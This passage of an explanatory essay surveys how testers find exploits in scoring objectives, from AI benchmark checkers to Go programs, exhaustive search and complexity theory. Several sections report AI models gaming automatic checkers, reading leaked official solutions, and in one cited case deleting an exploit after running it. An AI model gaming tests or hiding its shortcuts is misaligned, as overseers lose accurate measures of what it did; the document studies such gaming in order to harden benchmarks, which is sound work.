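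The second benchmark, FrontierMath, is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians contributed and that experts reviewed every problem for correctness. The reviewers also looked for exploits by checking whether anyone could easily guess the answer or reach it by a shortcut. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20.

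In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, before a full human review. Epoch released a new version a month later, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The estimate of one in 20 came from an early version of the benchmark, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the second human reviewers missed many of the same errors as the first.

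Here too, most of the errors probably caused good work to lose points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction in which several models turned out to have correctly answered a public problem as written, but the problem contained a mistake.

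These figures show that experts approved many faulty scoring rules even when they knew exactly what the rules were for, but the figures can't be used to estimate how many exploits human testers miss. Exploits may well be harder to catch, because a tester must first think of them, while a reviewer checking a mathematical answer has a definite claim to examine.

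## Current AI models as testers

An AI model can test an objective for far longer than a person with one free afternoon, and it can read a scoring program line by line. But it may still be weaker than the system that will eventually pursue the objective. In 2026, several research groups studied whether extra computing time can make up for that weakness.

Current AI models can find many exploits in automatically checked tasks. Zeng and colleagues gave 1,860 command-line tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told them to pass each task's automatic checker without doing the work. The models could not see the checker's code. They passed 4,848 times, and a judge model classified 3,632 of those passes (three quarters) as cheating. These exploits were spread over 409 tasks (22%) and are apparently the same collection that *Terminal Wrench* sorts into categories. Terminal-Bench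 2.0, a widely used test of AI agents, had exploits in 47 of its 89 tasks. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a reported exploit and found no false alarms.

### A weaker model repairing checkers against stronger ones

The same researchers then tested whether a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could protect the checkers from stronger models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

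The process first moves the checker into a separate container, a sealed-off copy of the computing environment. It copies over only the files the task asks for, so an agent can no longer tamper with the checker directly. Luna then reads the checker's code and gets three tries at earning full marks without doing the task. If it succeeds, it writes a repair. Before the process accepts the repair, a reviewer model looks for weakened tests, the new checker has to accept a set of known honest solutions, and a fresh copy of Luna has to solve the task honestly. Luna then attacks the repaired checker, and the cycle repeats for up to 15 rounds, usually stopping early if all three tries fail.

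Finally, the stronger models attack the result, making three attempts at each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They get either no extra information, a list of known tricks, or the checker's code. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attempts that cheated successfully.

| State of the checkers | No extra information | List of known tricks | Checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
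| Moved to a separate container | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

More rounds of repair kept helping, but most of the improvement came early. Without the code, Opus 5's success rate hardly moved after the fifth round. With the code, it was still falling at the fifteenth, by less than one percentage point per round. Sol's success rate with the code fell from 82.4% to 49.3%, and Gemini's from 83.3% to 40.2%. Nobody has run the process long enough to see whether these rates would approach zero or level off. The share of tasks Opus 5 solved honestly fell only slightly, from 93.1% before the repairs to 91.2% after them.

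The repairs seem to have secured some tasks and done little for the rest. After 15 rounds, Opus 5 with the code still cheated at least once on 73 of the 102 tasks, and it succeeded in about 88% of its attempts on those tasks. All three of its attempts failed on the other 29. Three failures are only modest evidence that a task is secure, because an exploit that works 30% of the time will fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

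Luna's advantages mattered more than the number of rounds. When Luna could not read the checker's code, 15 rounds of repair left Opus 5's success rate at 91.2%, only slightly better than with the separate container alone. When the checker stayed in the agent's own environment, the rate was 92.8%. A single repair based on attacks collected in advance, with the same safeguards for honest solutions, left it at 83.3%. The full process costs about six times as much per task as the single repair ($1.45 against $0.24), so some of its advantage may come from extra computing rather than from attacking again after each repair.

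Removing the safeguards for honest solutions further reduced Opus 5's cheating, to 57.5%, but also lowered its honest success rate to 71.2%. Similarly, a hospital could make its waiting-time score harder to cheat by refusing to count many legitimate schedules.

A stronger model can find exploits that the tester misses, as happened on one task from KernelBench, a benchmark that scores programs for graphics chips by their speed. The task was to average a large table of numbers quickly. GPT-5.6 Terra, the weaker model on this benchmark, found five exploits in turn, including one that calculated the answer once and reused it whenever the timer ran. After the fifth repair, Terra failed three times and the checker was declared robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit by doing the calculation on the computer's main processor, which the timer did not measure. Across the 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus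 5 with the code still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts after the repairs.

Zeng and colleagues' selection of the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks is also biased, because they used only tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on. This excludes tasks where Opus 5 finds an exploit and Luna finds none, which would be the clearest cases of a surrogate-optimizer gap. The results therefore show that a weaker model can often close the kinds of exploits it can find, but they provide less evidence about how often a stronger model finds an exploit where the weaker model found none.

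### Auditing a benchmark before anyone uses it

Testers can also examine a scoring system before any agent has attempted the tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to audit benchmarks. The agent maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, compares this with a list of eight common kinds of flaw, and builds and runs an exploit. The list includes answers that an agent can reach and checkers that trust output an agent can alter. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

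BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. A few flaws accounted for most of the exposed tasks, since many flaws affected only one task each, while a single flaw in how a benchmark separated agents from checkers could expose every task.

After another agent patched each benchmark, the original exploits' success rate fell close to zero. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, it found exploits that the first audit had missed, and only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that remained exploitable mostly ran the agent and the checker in the same environment. Wang and colleagues argue that code patches can't fix this because the flaw is in the design. Their finding is consistent with the large effect of the separate container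 in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of auditing and patching cut the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%, and on two of them to zero, meaning that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit. Wang and colleagues did not then test the patched versions with a stronger model, the step that exposed the unmeasured processor on KernelBench.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which checks for a wider range of faults. It gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings, and prompts it to find inconsistencies between them. In one task, the instructions required a list of drugs in chemical notation, but the scoring script checked for the drugs' names.

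Tu and colleagues ran it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had already been through several rounds of expert review. Their audits turned up 12 defects, which the benchmark's authors confirmed. They then measured how many of the 12 each of five models could find:

| Model | From the benchmark's files alone | With programs written by AI agents as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 |
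| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 |

Opus 4.6 was the best tester overall and the only one to identify a case of contaminated test data, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both pinpointed the one defect that it did not. Like a nurse working with a database administrator, models in a mixed team can find problems that the others miss.

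These recovery rates probably overstate BenchGuard's ability, because the 12 defects came from its own audits. A fairer test used BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, where experts working independently had corrected 17 of 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues split the corrections into 24 separate issues. The five models together exactly identified 20 of them, and the best single model identified 13. None flagged the ambiguous term "frequency ratio" in one question, but all five flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not flagged. The whole audit cost less than $15.

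BenchGuard provides less evidence about exploits than BenchJack does, because 21 of the 24 BIXBench issues were unclear or incomplete instructions, which usually cause good work to lose marks.

### What showed up only with newer models

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, instead examined 3,810 ordinary runs in which an agent had passed a task, drawn from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. Two judge models read each run, and a third decided where they disagreed. The judges labelled a pass *unearned* if the agent had not shown the ability the task was meant to test, and a *violation* if there was also evidence that the agent deliberately used a shortcut that affected its score. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31.

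On SWE-bench Pro, the programming benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, violations rose steeply from one generation of models to the next and then fell:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 (2%) |
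| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

Fable 5 committed violations on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 committed none, and the reverse happened on one task. GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 Codex committed none, and the reverse again happened on one task. Most violations involved reading the official solution, which was still in the project's saved history.

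A tester who had watched only the earlier models would have concluded that this exploit hardly mattered. Those models could probably have used it, since reading a project's history takes little skill, but they mostly didn't. Watching how a model normally behaves is therefore a poor way to find out what a later one will do. Telling a model to cheat, as Zeng and colleagues and BenchJack do, is better but still has limits. BenchJack's exploit for SWE-bench Pro relied on weak separation and trust in altered output, not on the saved solutions. Its list of flaws does include answers that a model can reach, but anyone who patched only the exploit it demonstrated could have left open the one that models went on to use.

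Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks and had agents try them again. On one task, their patch blocked the command that had revealed a protected file, and the recorded exploit no longer worked. But in one of seven attempts by fresh agents, the agent read another copy of the file stored elsewhere. On a task about reconstructing a robot's design, three models had downloaded the same description from different places. Blocking any one address would not have helped, so the researchers blocked all outside network access. After that, Fable 5 solved the task honestly in one of three attempts, and the other models failed every time.

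### Whether greater ability closes exploits or hides them

The newest models in that study cheated much less, and other evidence points the same way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents long programming projects with two sets of tests. The agents could see the tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. An agent that games the visible tests should do worse on the hidden ones, and the difference between the two scores was smaller for stronger models.

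One explanation is that a stronger model has less need for shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. It passed 96 of 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks with no violations, and GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on 71 of the 104, so Astra must have solved most of those 71 without cheating. Fable 5.1's results fit less well. It passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. On these tasks, Fable 5.1 had mostly stopped cheating but could not solve them legitimately.

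The drop may also be unrelated to the models. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to project histories and the internet, and they do not attribute the drop to better alignment.

Stronger models may also hide exploits better. A smaller gap between results on visible and hidden tests shows that models are failing fewer hidden tests, but it would not reveal an exploit that passes both sets. The judges in Luo and colleagues' study could also miss exploits. In the cases they describe, the judges were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, both older than GPT-6 Astra. If Astra cheated in a way that these models did not recognize, the count would still be zero. Some evidence of concealment comes from an Anthropic report, cited by Wang and colleagues, about a model that deleted its exploit after running it.

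Both effects probably occur, but neither removes the exploit from the objective. Opus 5 appears in two of these studies, which allows a rough comparison. In ordinary runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Luo and colleagues' judges found violations on 3 of the 67 tasks it had passed (4.5%). When Zeng and colleagues told it to cheat on their Terminal-Bench tasks, it succeeded in 69.9% of attempts before any repairs, even without seeing the code. The tasks differ, and Zeng and colleagues chose ones known to be exploitable, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If a hospital's scheduling system has never tampered with the clock, that is some evidence of how it usually behaves, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if further training rewarded it for shorter recorded waits.

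### Weak players that beat a strong Go program

A tester may not need to be good at the task at all. KataGo is a program that plays Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves, but the adversary played repeatedly against the fixed copy and used KataGo's own neural network to predict how KataGo would reply to each possible move. This took only a fraction of the computing power used to train KataGo.

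The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, but human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then gradually surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had never played, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

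*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against this weakness: training KataGo on positions that featured the ring, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known adversaries, but none withstood newly trained ones. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

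These results show that a tester's general ability can be a poor guide to what it will find. The adversary was a much weaker player than its target, and a curve based on general ability, like the one Panfilov and colleagues fitted, would have predicted failure. But it had unlimited practice against a target that never changed. A written objective doesn't change either, so designers could train a modest model against it in the same way, instead of asking a more capable one to think up exploits.

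However, KataGo was the target in these experiments, so it corresponds to the hospital's waiting-time score, not to the stronger scheduling system whose exploits the testers are trying to anticipate. The experiments show that a weak player can find one serious weakness, but not that it can find every kind of weakness a stronger player would. The defences suggest that a weak player cannot, since each new adversary still found a way to win after earlier rounds of testing and repair.

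The adversary also had better conditions than most testers get. The rules of Go define which moves are legal, and the result of each game is indisputable. The hospital's testers, by contrast, did not know that the system could alter the clock.

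## Brute-force search as a tester

A person gives a search program a list of possible actions and a rule for scoring the results, and the program tries combinations. It lacks a nurse's judgment and a language model's general knowledge, but it is fast, and one kind of search comes with a guarantee that no person or language model can offer.

*Exhaustive enumeration* tries every combination up to some limit. *Random sampling* draws combinations by chance. *Local search* starts from one combination, makes small changes and keeps any that raise the score, until no small change helps. If enumeration finds no exploit at the hospital, the managers know none exists within the limit. If random sampling finds none, they know only that exploits are probably rare among the combinations the sampler tends to draw. A local search that finds none shows even less, because it may have stopped at an ordinary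 schedule whose score no small change could raise.

The managers still have to judge the results, but enumeration makes that fairly easy because the program can sort every option by score and the managers can read down from the top. If reordering the queue comes first, no other option within the limit scores higher.

### What enumeration costs

If a scheduling plan has 20 steps with 10 choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checks a billion plans a second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to check them all. It could check every 10-step plan in ten seconds, but each extra step multiplies the time by ten. A computer a thousand times faster could search plans only three steps longer in the same time.

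Skipping cases that cannot matter sometimes makes brute-force search much faster. In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues (2003) used a program called Korat, which lists every valid test input up to a given size. They tested it on structures including search trees, a common way of storing items in order. For trees of up to seven items, there are about 2.3 × 10²⁰ ways to fill in the fields, valid or not, which is more than twice the number of 20-step plans. Korat produced all 41,300 valid inputs in about nine seconds. It records which fields the validity check reads. If the check rejects a candidate after reading three fields, changing the other fields can't make it valid, so Korat skips every candidate with the same values in those three fields. It also skips duplicates, much as a hospital could skip schedules that differ only in swapping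 two interchangeable nurses.

Someone has to find ways to make brute-force search manageable, though. Coppit, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, tested Galileo, a tool that NASA uses to estimate how reliable complex systems are. Galileo takes diagrams of possible failures, and the first attempt to generate these diagrams stalled beyond three events. The researchers then generated simplified diagrams and filled in the missing details afterwards. This let them run more than 250,000 tests, which revealed faults in Galileo, in their own specification and in the program they used to check Galileo's answers.

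### Bounded model checking

Engineers use a similar method for systems that change over time. A *model checker* takes a description of a system's states and the moves between them, and looks for a sequence of moves that breaks a rule. *Bounded model checking* limits the length of the sequence. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes a search that starts with a limit of zero steps and raises it until it finds a violation. If the search runs out of time first, a longer violation may still exist.

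A clean result covers sequences of every length if the length limit is high enough. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) explains that a *completeness threshold* is a number *k* such that, if the system can break the rule at all, it can do so within *k* steps. Suppose the hospital's records system can reach any of its possible states within 12 steps. Checking every sequence of up to 12 steps would then settle whether the scheduling system can ever cause a wrong clock. With 10 choices per step, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences, which would take about 19 minutes to check at a billion a second.

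Finding a low threshold is the difficult part. According to *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, the obvious upper limit grows exponentially with the number of bits in the system's state. With only 40 bits, the limit is about a trillion steps.

A proof about the particular system can sometimes extend the results of a brute-force search to cases it did not check. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) gives an example program with two size parameters, one of them the length of a list. A proof shows that checking a single value of the other parameter covers all its values, so testers can spend the time they save on longer lists. The result still holds only up to the longest list they check. Like any other tester, a model checker also misses exploits that use actions left out of its description of the system.

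### Do most faults show up in small cases?

Testers who can't reach a proven threshold often rely on the *small-scope hypothesis*, which Coppit and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Daniel Jackson. According to this hypothesis, most faults show up in some small case, so trying every small case will find most of them. Late registration fits this pattern because one patient and one doctor are enough to expose it.

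Marinov and colleagues checked the hypothesis on ten data structures, such as lists and trees. For each one, they made between 200 and 300 faulty copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. They tested the copies on every valid input up to a maximum size of four to seven items, depending on the structure. The tests caught more than 90% of the faulty copies for eight of the ten structures. For one of the other two, every uncaught copy they inspected behaved exactly like the original, so no test could have caught it.

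One planted fault shows why the limit matters. It made a loop in the search-tree program run forever, but only for trees of five or more items. Tests on trees of up to four items ran every line of the code but did not reveal the fault.

*Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) also supports small size limits. Its tests were meant to distinguish rival specifications, and a limit of three was close to ideal. Higher limits took much longer and did not produce more compact test sets.

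*On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) gives more mixed evidence. The researchers planted faults in programs that state the rules of a problem and leave a general solver to find the answers. Small tests caught most of the faults, but for some programs the share caught jumped abruptly as the tests grew. For a labyrinth puzzle, tests with up to six distinct names or numbers caught 6% of the faulty versions, tests with up to seven caught 7%, and tests with up to eight caught 94%. The researchers treat a rate that stops rising as a hint that the surviving versions are harmless, and they check a sample by hand. For the labyrinth puzzle, stopping at seven would have wrongly suggested that most of the faulty versions were harmless.

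They also proved that, even for a fairly simple class of programs, no general procedure can determine whether passing every test up to a given size means a program is correct.

Some faults and exploits appear only when tests reach a certain size. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) reports that medium-sized tests worked best for most of its benchmark programs, but a noughts-and-crosses program had no valid inputs until the tests included arrays of nine entries. Suppose the hospital's software stores each recorded wait in a three-digit field, so that 1,000 minutes appears as 000. A system could then get a perfect score by making patients wait 16 hours and 40 minutes. A tester who simulates only an eight-hour shift would never find this exploit.

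The hypothesis is a sensible reason to start with small cases. Many exploits that AI agents have used on coding tasks are also short, such as replacing a timer. But these studies measured how many planted mistakes the tests caught, and an optimizer's exploits are not a random sample of mistakes. It may put together a long series of actions because the result scores well. The hospital therefore can't tell from a 90% catch rate for planted mistakes what share of exploits it would catch.

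### Why more samples do not make a better optimizer

Random sampling can try large cases that enumeration can't cover, but neither method is reliably better. In *Testing Container Classes*, Sharma, Gligoric and colleagues (2011) compared random testing with a leading systematic method on 13 programs for storing collections of data. Random testing did better on four, the systematic method on five, and the other four were inconclusive. Random testing also found three real bugs that earlier advanced techniques had missed. Marinov and colleagues compared testing every input up to a given size with testing an equal number of random inputs up to one size larger. The complete set did better on five data structures, worse on two and equally well on three.

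The chance of drawing a particular exploit matters much more. Suppose the surrogate proposes it with probability 10⁻⁹ on each draw and the target optimizer proposes it with probability 10⁻². The surrogate then needs a billion draws on average to find it, which takes about 32 years at one draw per second. The target needs a hundred draws on average, which takes less than two minutes at the same rate.

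A moderate advantage at each step can create a gap this large. If an exploit takes nine steps in a row, a surrogate with a 10% chance of choosing each step correctly gets all nine right with probability 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A target with a 60% chance at each step succeeds with probability 0.6⁹, or about one in a hundred. The target is about ten million times as likely to find the exploit, even though it is only six times as likely to get any one step right.

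More draws give the surrogate more chances to find an exploit, but they don't change what it tends to propose, and a stronger optimizer proposes different options. In principle, enough draws would find any exploit the surrogate has some chance of proposing, but the number needed depends on how likely the surrogate is to propose an exploit that nobody has seen.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) contains a small example of the value of better proposals. It describes Dirigo, a tool that compares numerical programs by checking one place in their output at a time. Of the 226 bugs Dirigo found this way, 218 appeared at the first place it checked. The two rarest affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of places. Dirigo found them after 32 and 1,289 checks, respectively, when it used a heuristic to choose where to look next. When it went through the places in order, it still hadn't found them after 668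 and 9,083 checks.

Random draws would have taken about 333 checks on average to find one bug and 1,000 to find the other, so the heuristic was much quicker than chance on one and no quicker on the other. Two bugs are too few to say how much it helps in general. Still, the result shows that 9,083 badly chosen checks can be less useful than 1,289 better ones.

Zeng and colleagues' repair experiment suggests the same for AI testers. Reading the checker's code changed the attacks Luna tried and helped more than extra rounds of repair did.

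An exploit that is rare in testing may be common in use. A system that finds an exploit once in a billion actions and takes a million actions a second will find it about every 17 minutes. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that subtle bugs survive design reviews and stress tests, partly because people are poor at judging how often "extremely rare" combinations of events occur in systems that handle millions of requests a second.

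### A problem that traps local search

Local search can fail completely, even though it looks more intelligent than random sampling because each step builds on the last. A well-known example from computer science is the travelling-salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit every city once and return home at the lowest total cost, given the cost of travelling between each pair of cities. Local search starts with a more or less random tour and swaps a few links at a time. It stops at a *local optimum*, a tour that no such swap makes cheaper.

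*On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, 1977) proves that local search can't guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the lowest cost if each step takes a reasonable amount of time. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproven claim that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

A year later, Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1978), in *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems*, built cases that trap local search. Their building block is a group of eight cities called a diamond, with four corners named north, south, east and west. A tour that avoids long links can visit all eight cities in only two ways, by going between east and west or between north and south.

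The construction joins *k* diamonds, containing 8*k* cities in total, into a ring by linking the east corner of each diamond to the west corner of the next. Every link on this east–west tour has weight 1, so the whole tour has weight 8*k*. Links between the north or south corners of different diamonds have weight 0, except those from the first diamond's north corner, which have weight *M*, where *M* can be arbitrarily large. Each diamond also has two internal links of weight 0 that the east–west tour does not use. All remaining links have weight 2*M*.

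A north–south tour has to use one of the links that cost *M*. Its other links between diamonds cost 0, and its path through each diamond costs 5, so the whole tour costs *M* + 5*k*. These tours are the second cheapest, and there are 2ᵏ⁻¹(*k* − 1)! of them, because the diamonds can come in any order and the tour can go through each in either direction.

To get from one of these tours to the best one, a search has to replace 3*k* links at once, two inside each diamond and one between each pair of neighbouring diamonds. It can't switch one diamond at a time, because any tour that mixes the two directions needs more of the expensive links. No change of fewer than 3*k* links makes the tour cheaper, so a search limited to smaller changes stays on that tour.

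With *k* = 5, there are 40 cities. The best tour costs 40, and 384 trapping tours cost *M* + 25 each. If *M* is a million, each trapping tour costs about 25,000 times as much as the best one. To escape from a trapping tour, a search would have to change 15 links at once. There are about 40 billion ways to choose which 15 of the 40 links to remove, before counting the ways to reconnect the pieces. Listing every tour is no easier, since 40 cities have about 10⁴⁶ tours.

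Papadimitriou and Steiglitz ran two local-search programs on these problems. One, called 3-opt, changes up to three links at a time. The other, by Lin and Kernighan, can make longer chains of changes and was perhaps the best such method known at the time. They also ran the Lin-Kernighan program on an easier version of the problems, in which travelling directly between two cities never costs more than going through a third. The table shows how often each program found the best tour.

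| Program and problem | 24 cities | 40 cities |
|---|---|---|
| 3-opt, original problem | 0 of 39 | 0 of 21 |
| Lin–Kernighan, original problem | 0 of 56 | 0 of 43 |
| Lin–Kernighan, easier version | 24 of 66 | 3 of 58 |

Lin–Kernighan ended at one of the trapping tours in 89 of its 99 runs on the original problem, even though it had found the best solution to a standard difficult problem in all 12 of its trials.

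This example becomes a test of an objective if lower-cost tours score higher and the designers would reject the best tour. The best tour is then an exploit that the tester never finds. The tester restarts the search dozens of times and keeps getting the same score, which looks like strong evidence that nothing better exists. Another 40 runs would probably return that score again.

The hospital could have a similar trap if an exploit needs three changes together. Suppose the system could open a short-stay unit, move patients there and record them as discharged. Opening the unit takes nurses from the emergency department, so waits get longer. If moving patients also takes staff time, and the software allows discharges only from the unit, no single change improves the score. A search that changes one setting at a time would reject the first step and never find the combination.

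Papadimitriou and Steiglitz designed their problems to be difficult, so their results don't show how often ordinary objectives contain such traps. The easier version also shows that a problem's structure can limit the damage. When going directly between two cities never costs more than going through a third, they prove that the second-cheapest tour of *n* cities costs at most a fraction 2/*n* more than the cheapest, or 5% more for 40 cities.

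A target optimizer that also works by small changes might get stuck in the same places as the surrogate, and the exploit would then do no harm. But a target that searches differently could find the exploit. If it first rules out every link that costs *M* or more, the exploit is the only tour left.

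## How hard it is to check what a maximizer would do

A tester whose search keeps getting stuck, like the programs that Papadimitriou and Steiglitz trapped, might try to learn only whether the designers would reject the highest-scoring option, without finding the option itself. In the 1980s, computer scientists showed that this is in general no easier than finding the option, even though a yes or no carries much less information than a whole schedule.

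In their results, the tester has two fast programs. One computes the score of any option, and the other decides whether the option is *bad*, meaning that the designers would reject it whatever its score. The hospital's managers are worse off because they have no program of the second kind and must look at each option themselves.

### Quick answers and quick evidence

Computer scientists call a method quick if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If 100 bits describe an option, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ options at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a quick method can solve.

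The class *NP* contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some assignment of values. Finding such an assignment may take a very long time, but checking one is quick. Satisfiability is also *NP-complete*, so a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP.

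The class *coNP* contains the problems in which every "no", rather than every "yes", has a certificate. One example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. A single assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no", but no one knows of short evidence that would always prove a "yes". This problem is coNP-complete. Most researchers believe that P, NP and coNP are three different classes, though nobody has proved it.

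An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain type in one step. A program with an NP oracle can ask "does any option score at least 50?" and learn whether one exists, but not which one. The class *P^NP* contains the problems that a quick program can solve with such an oracle, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. It contains everything in NP and coNP, and researchers generally believe that it contains more. *Completeness in the Boolean Hierarchy* (Riege and Rothe, 2006) surveys how these classes nest.

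### Four checks on one objective

A tester can ask four different things about an objective, and they are easy to confuse.

| Check | Question | Difficulty in general | Short evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness | Is this option bad? | Quick, by assumption | Not needed |
| Threshold | Does some bad option score at least *t*? | NP-complete | For "yes": the bad option |
| Optimality | Is this option the best? | coNP-complete | For "no": a better option |
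| Maximizer | Is the best option bad? | Complete for P^NP | None known for either answer |

The threshold check, which asks whether some bad option scores at least a given threshold, is NP-complete. It is in NP because such an option is its own certificate. It is NP-hard because it includes satisfiability as a special case. For any formula, we can treat each assignment as an option, give every option a score of 1, and count an option as bad if it makes the formula true. Some bad option then scores at least 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

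The managers hope that no bad option scores at least *t*, but confirming this is coNP-complete. One exploit is enough to refute an objective, no matter who finds it, whereas in general nobody can give the managers a short proof that no exploit exists.

### Confirming that an option is the best

Suppose someone shows the tester an excellent option and claims that nothing beats it. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved how hard that claim is to confirm for the travelling salesman problem. They start with the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a round trip along the lines of a network can visit every point exactly once. They show that this problem stays NP-complete even when we are given a path that visits every point once but whose two ends have no line between them.

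Each point then becomes a city. The distance between two cities is 1 if the network has a line between them and 2 if it does not. Joining the ends of the given path makes a tour with one link of length 2, so with 40 cities the tour has length 41. A tour of length 40 exists only if the network has a round trip. Deciding whether the tour of length 41 can be improved is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether it is the shortest is coNP-complete.

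Checking a tour is no easier if the tester asks only whether it is close to the best. Suppose the tester would accept any tour that costs at most twice the minimum. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz raise the cost of the missing links, in this case from 2 to 42, so the given tour now costs 39 + 42 = 81. If the network has a round trip, the best tour costs 40, and the given one exceeds the tester's limit of 80 by 1. If the network has no round trip, every tour uses a missing link, and the given one is the best possible. The same construction works for any fixed percentage, so checking whether a tour is within 1,000% of the best is as hard as checking whether it is the best.

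They also show that deciding whether a particular link appears in any shortest tour is at least as hard as every problem in NP. This is close to the maximizer check, since it concerns a property of the best option rather than the option itself.

### Finding out whether the best option is bad

With an NP oracle, a tester can settle the maximizer check in two stages. She first finds the top score by binary search. If scores run from 0 to 1,000, she asks whether any option scores at least 500, then at least 750 or 250 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range, which takes about ten questions. If the top score is 812, she then asks whether any bad option scores exactly 812. If so, a maximizer is bad. *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in OT* uses the same two stages for a problem in linguistics. In the theory it studies, the winning form of a word is the one that best satisfies a ranked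 list of constraints, and the two stages decide whether that winner belongs to a given set.

Each question halves the range of possible scores, so an objective with 2¹⁰⁰ possible scores needs about 100 questions. The maximizer check is therefore in P^NP.

To show that checking what a maximizer would do is as hard as any problem in P^NP, we can start with a Boolean formula and let the options be strings of bits, one bit for each variable, where 1 means true. A string that satisfies the formula scores its value as a binary number plus one, and every other string scores zero. The plus one ensures that a satisfying string of all zeros still beats the strings that fail. A satisfying string is bad if its last bit is 1.

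With three bits and the formula "not both the first and the third bit", the scores are as follows.

| String | Satisfies the formula | Score | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | yes | 7 | no |
| 100 | yes | 5 | no |
| 011 | yes | 4 | yes |
| 010 | yes | 3 | no |
| 001 | yes | 2 | yes |
| 000 | yes | 1 | no |
| 101 | no | 0 | no |
| 111 | no | 0 | no |

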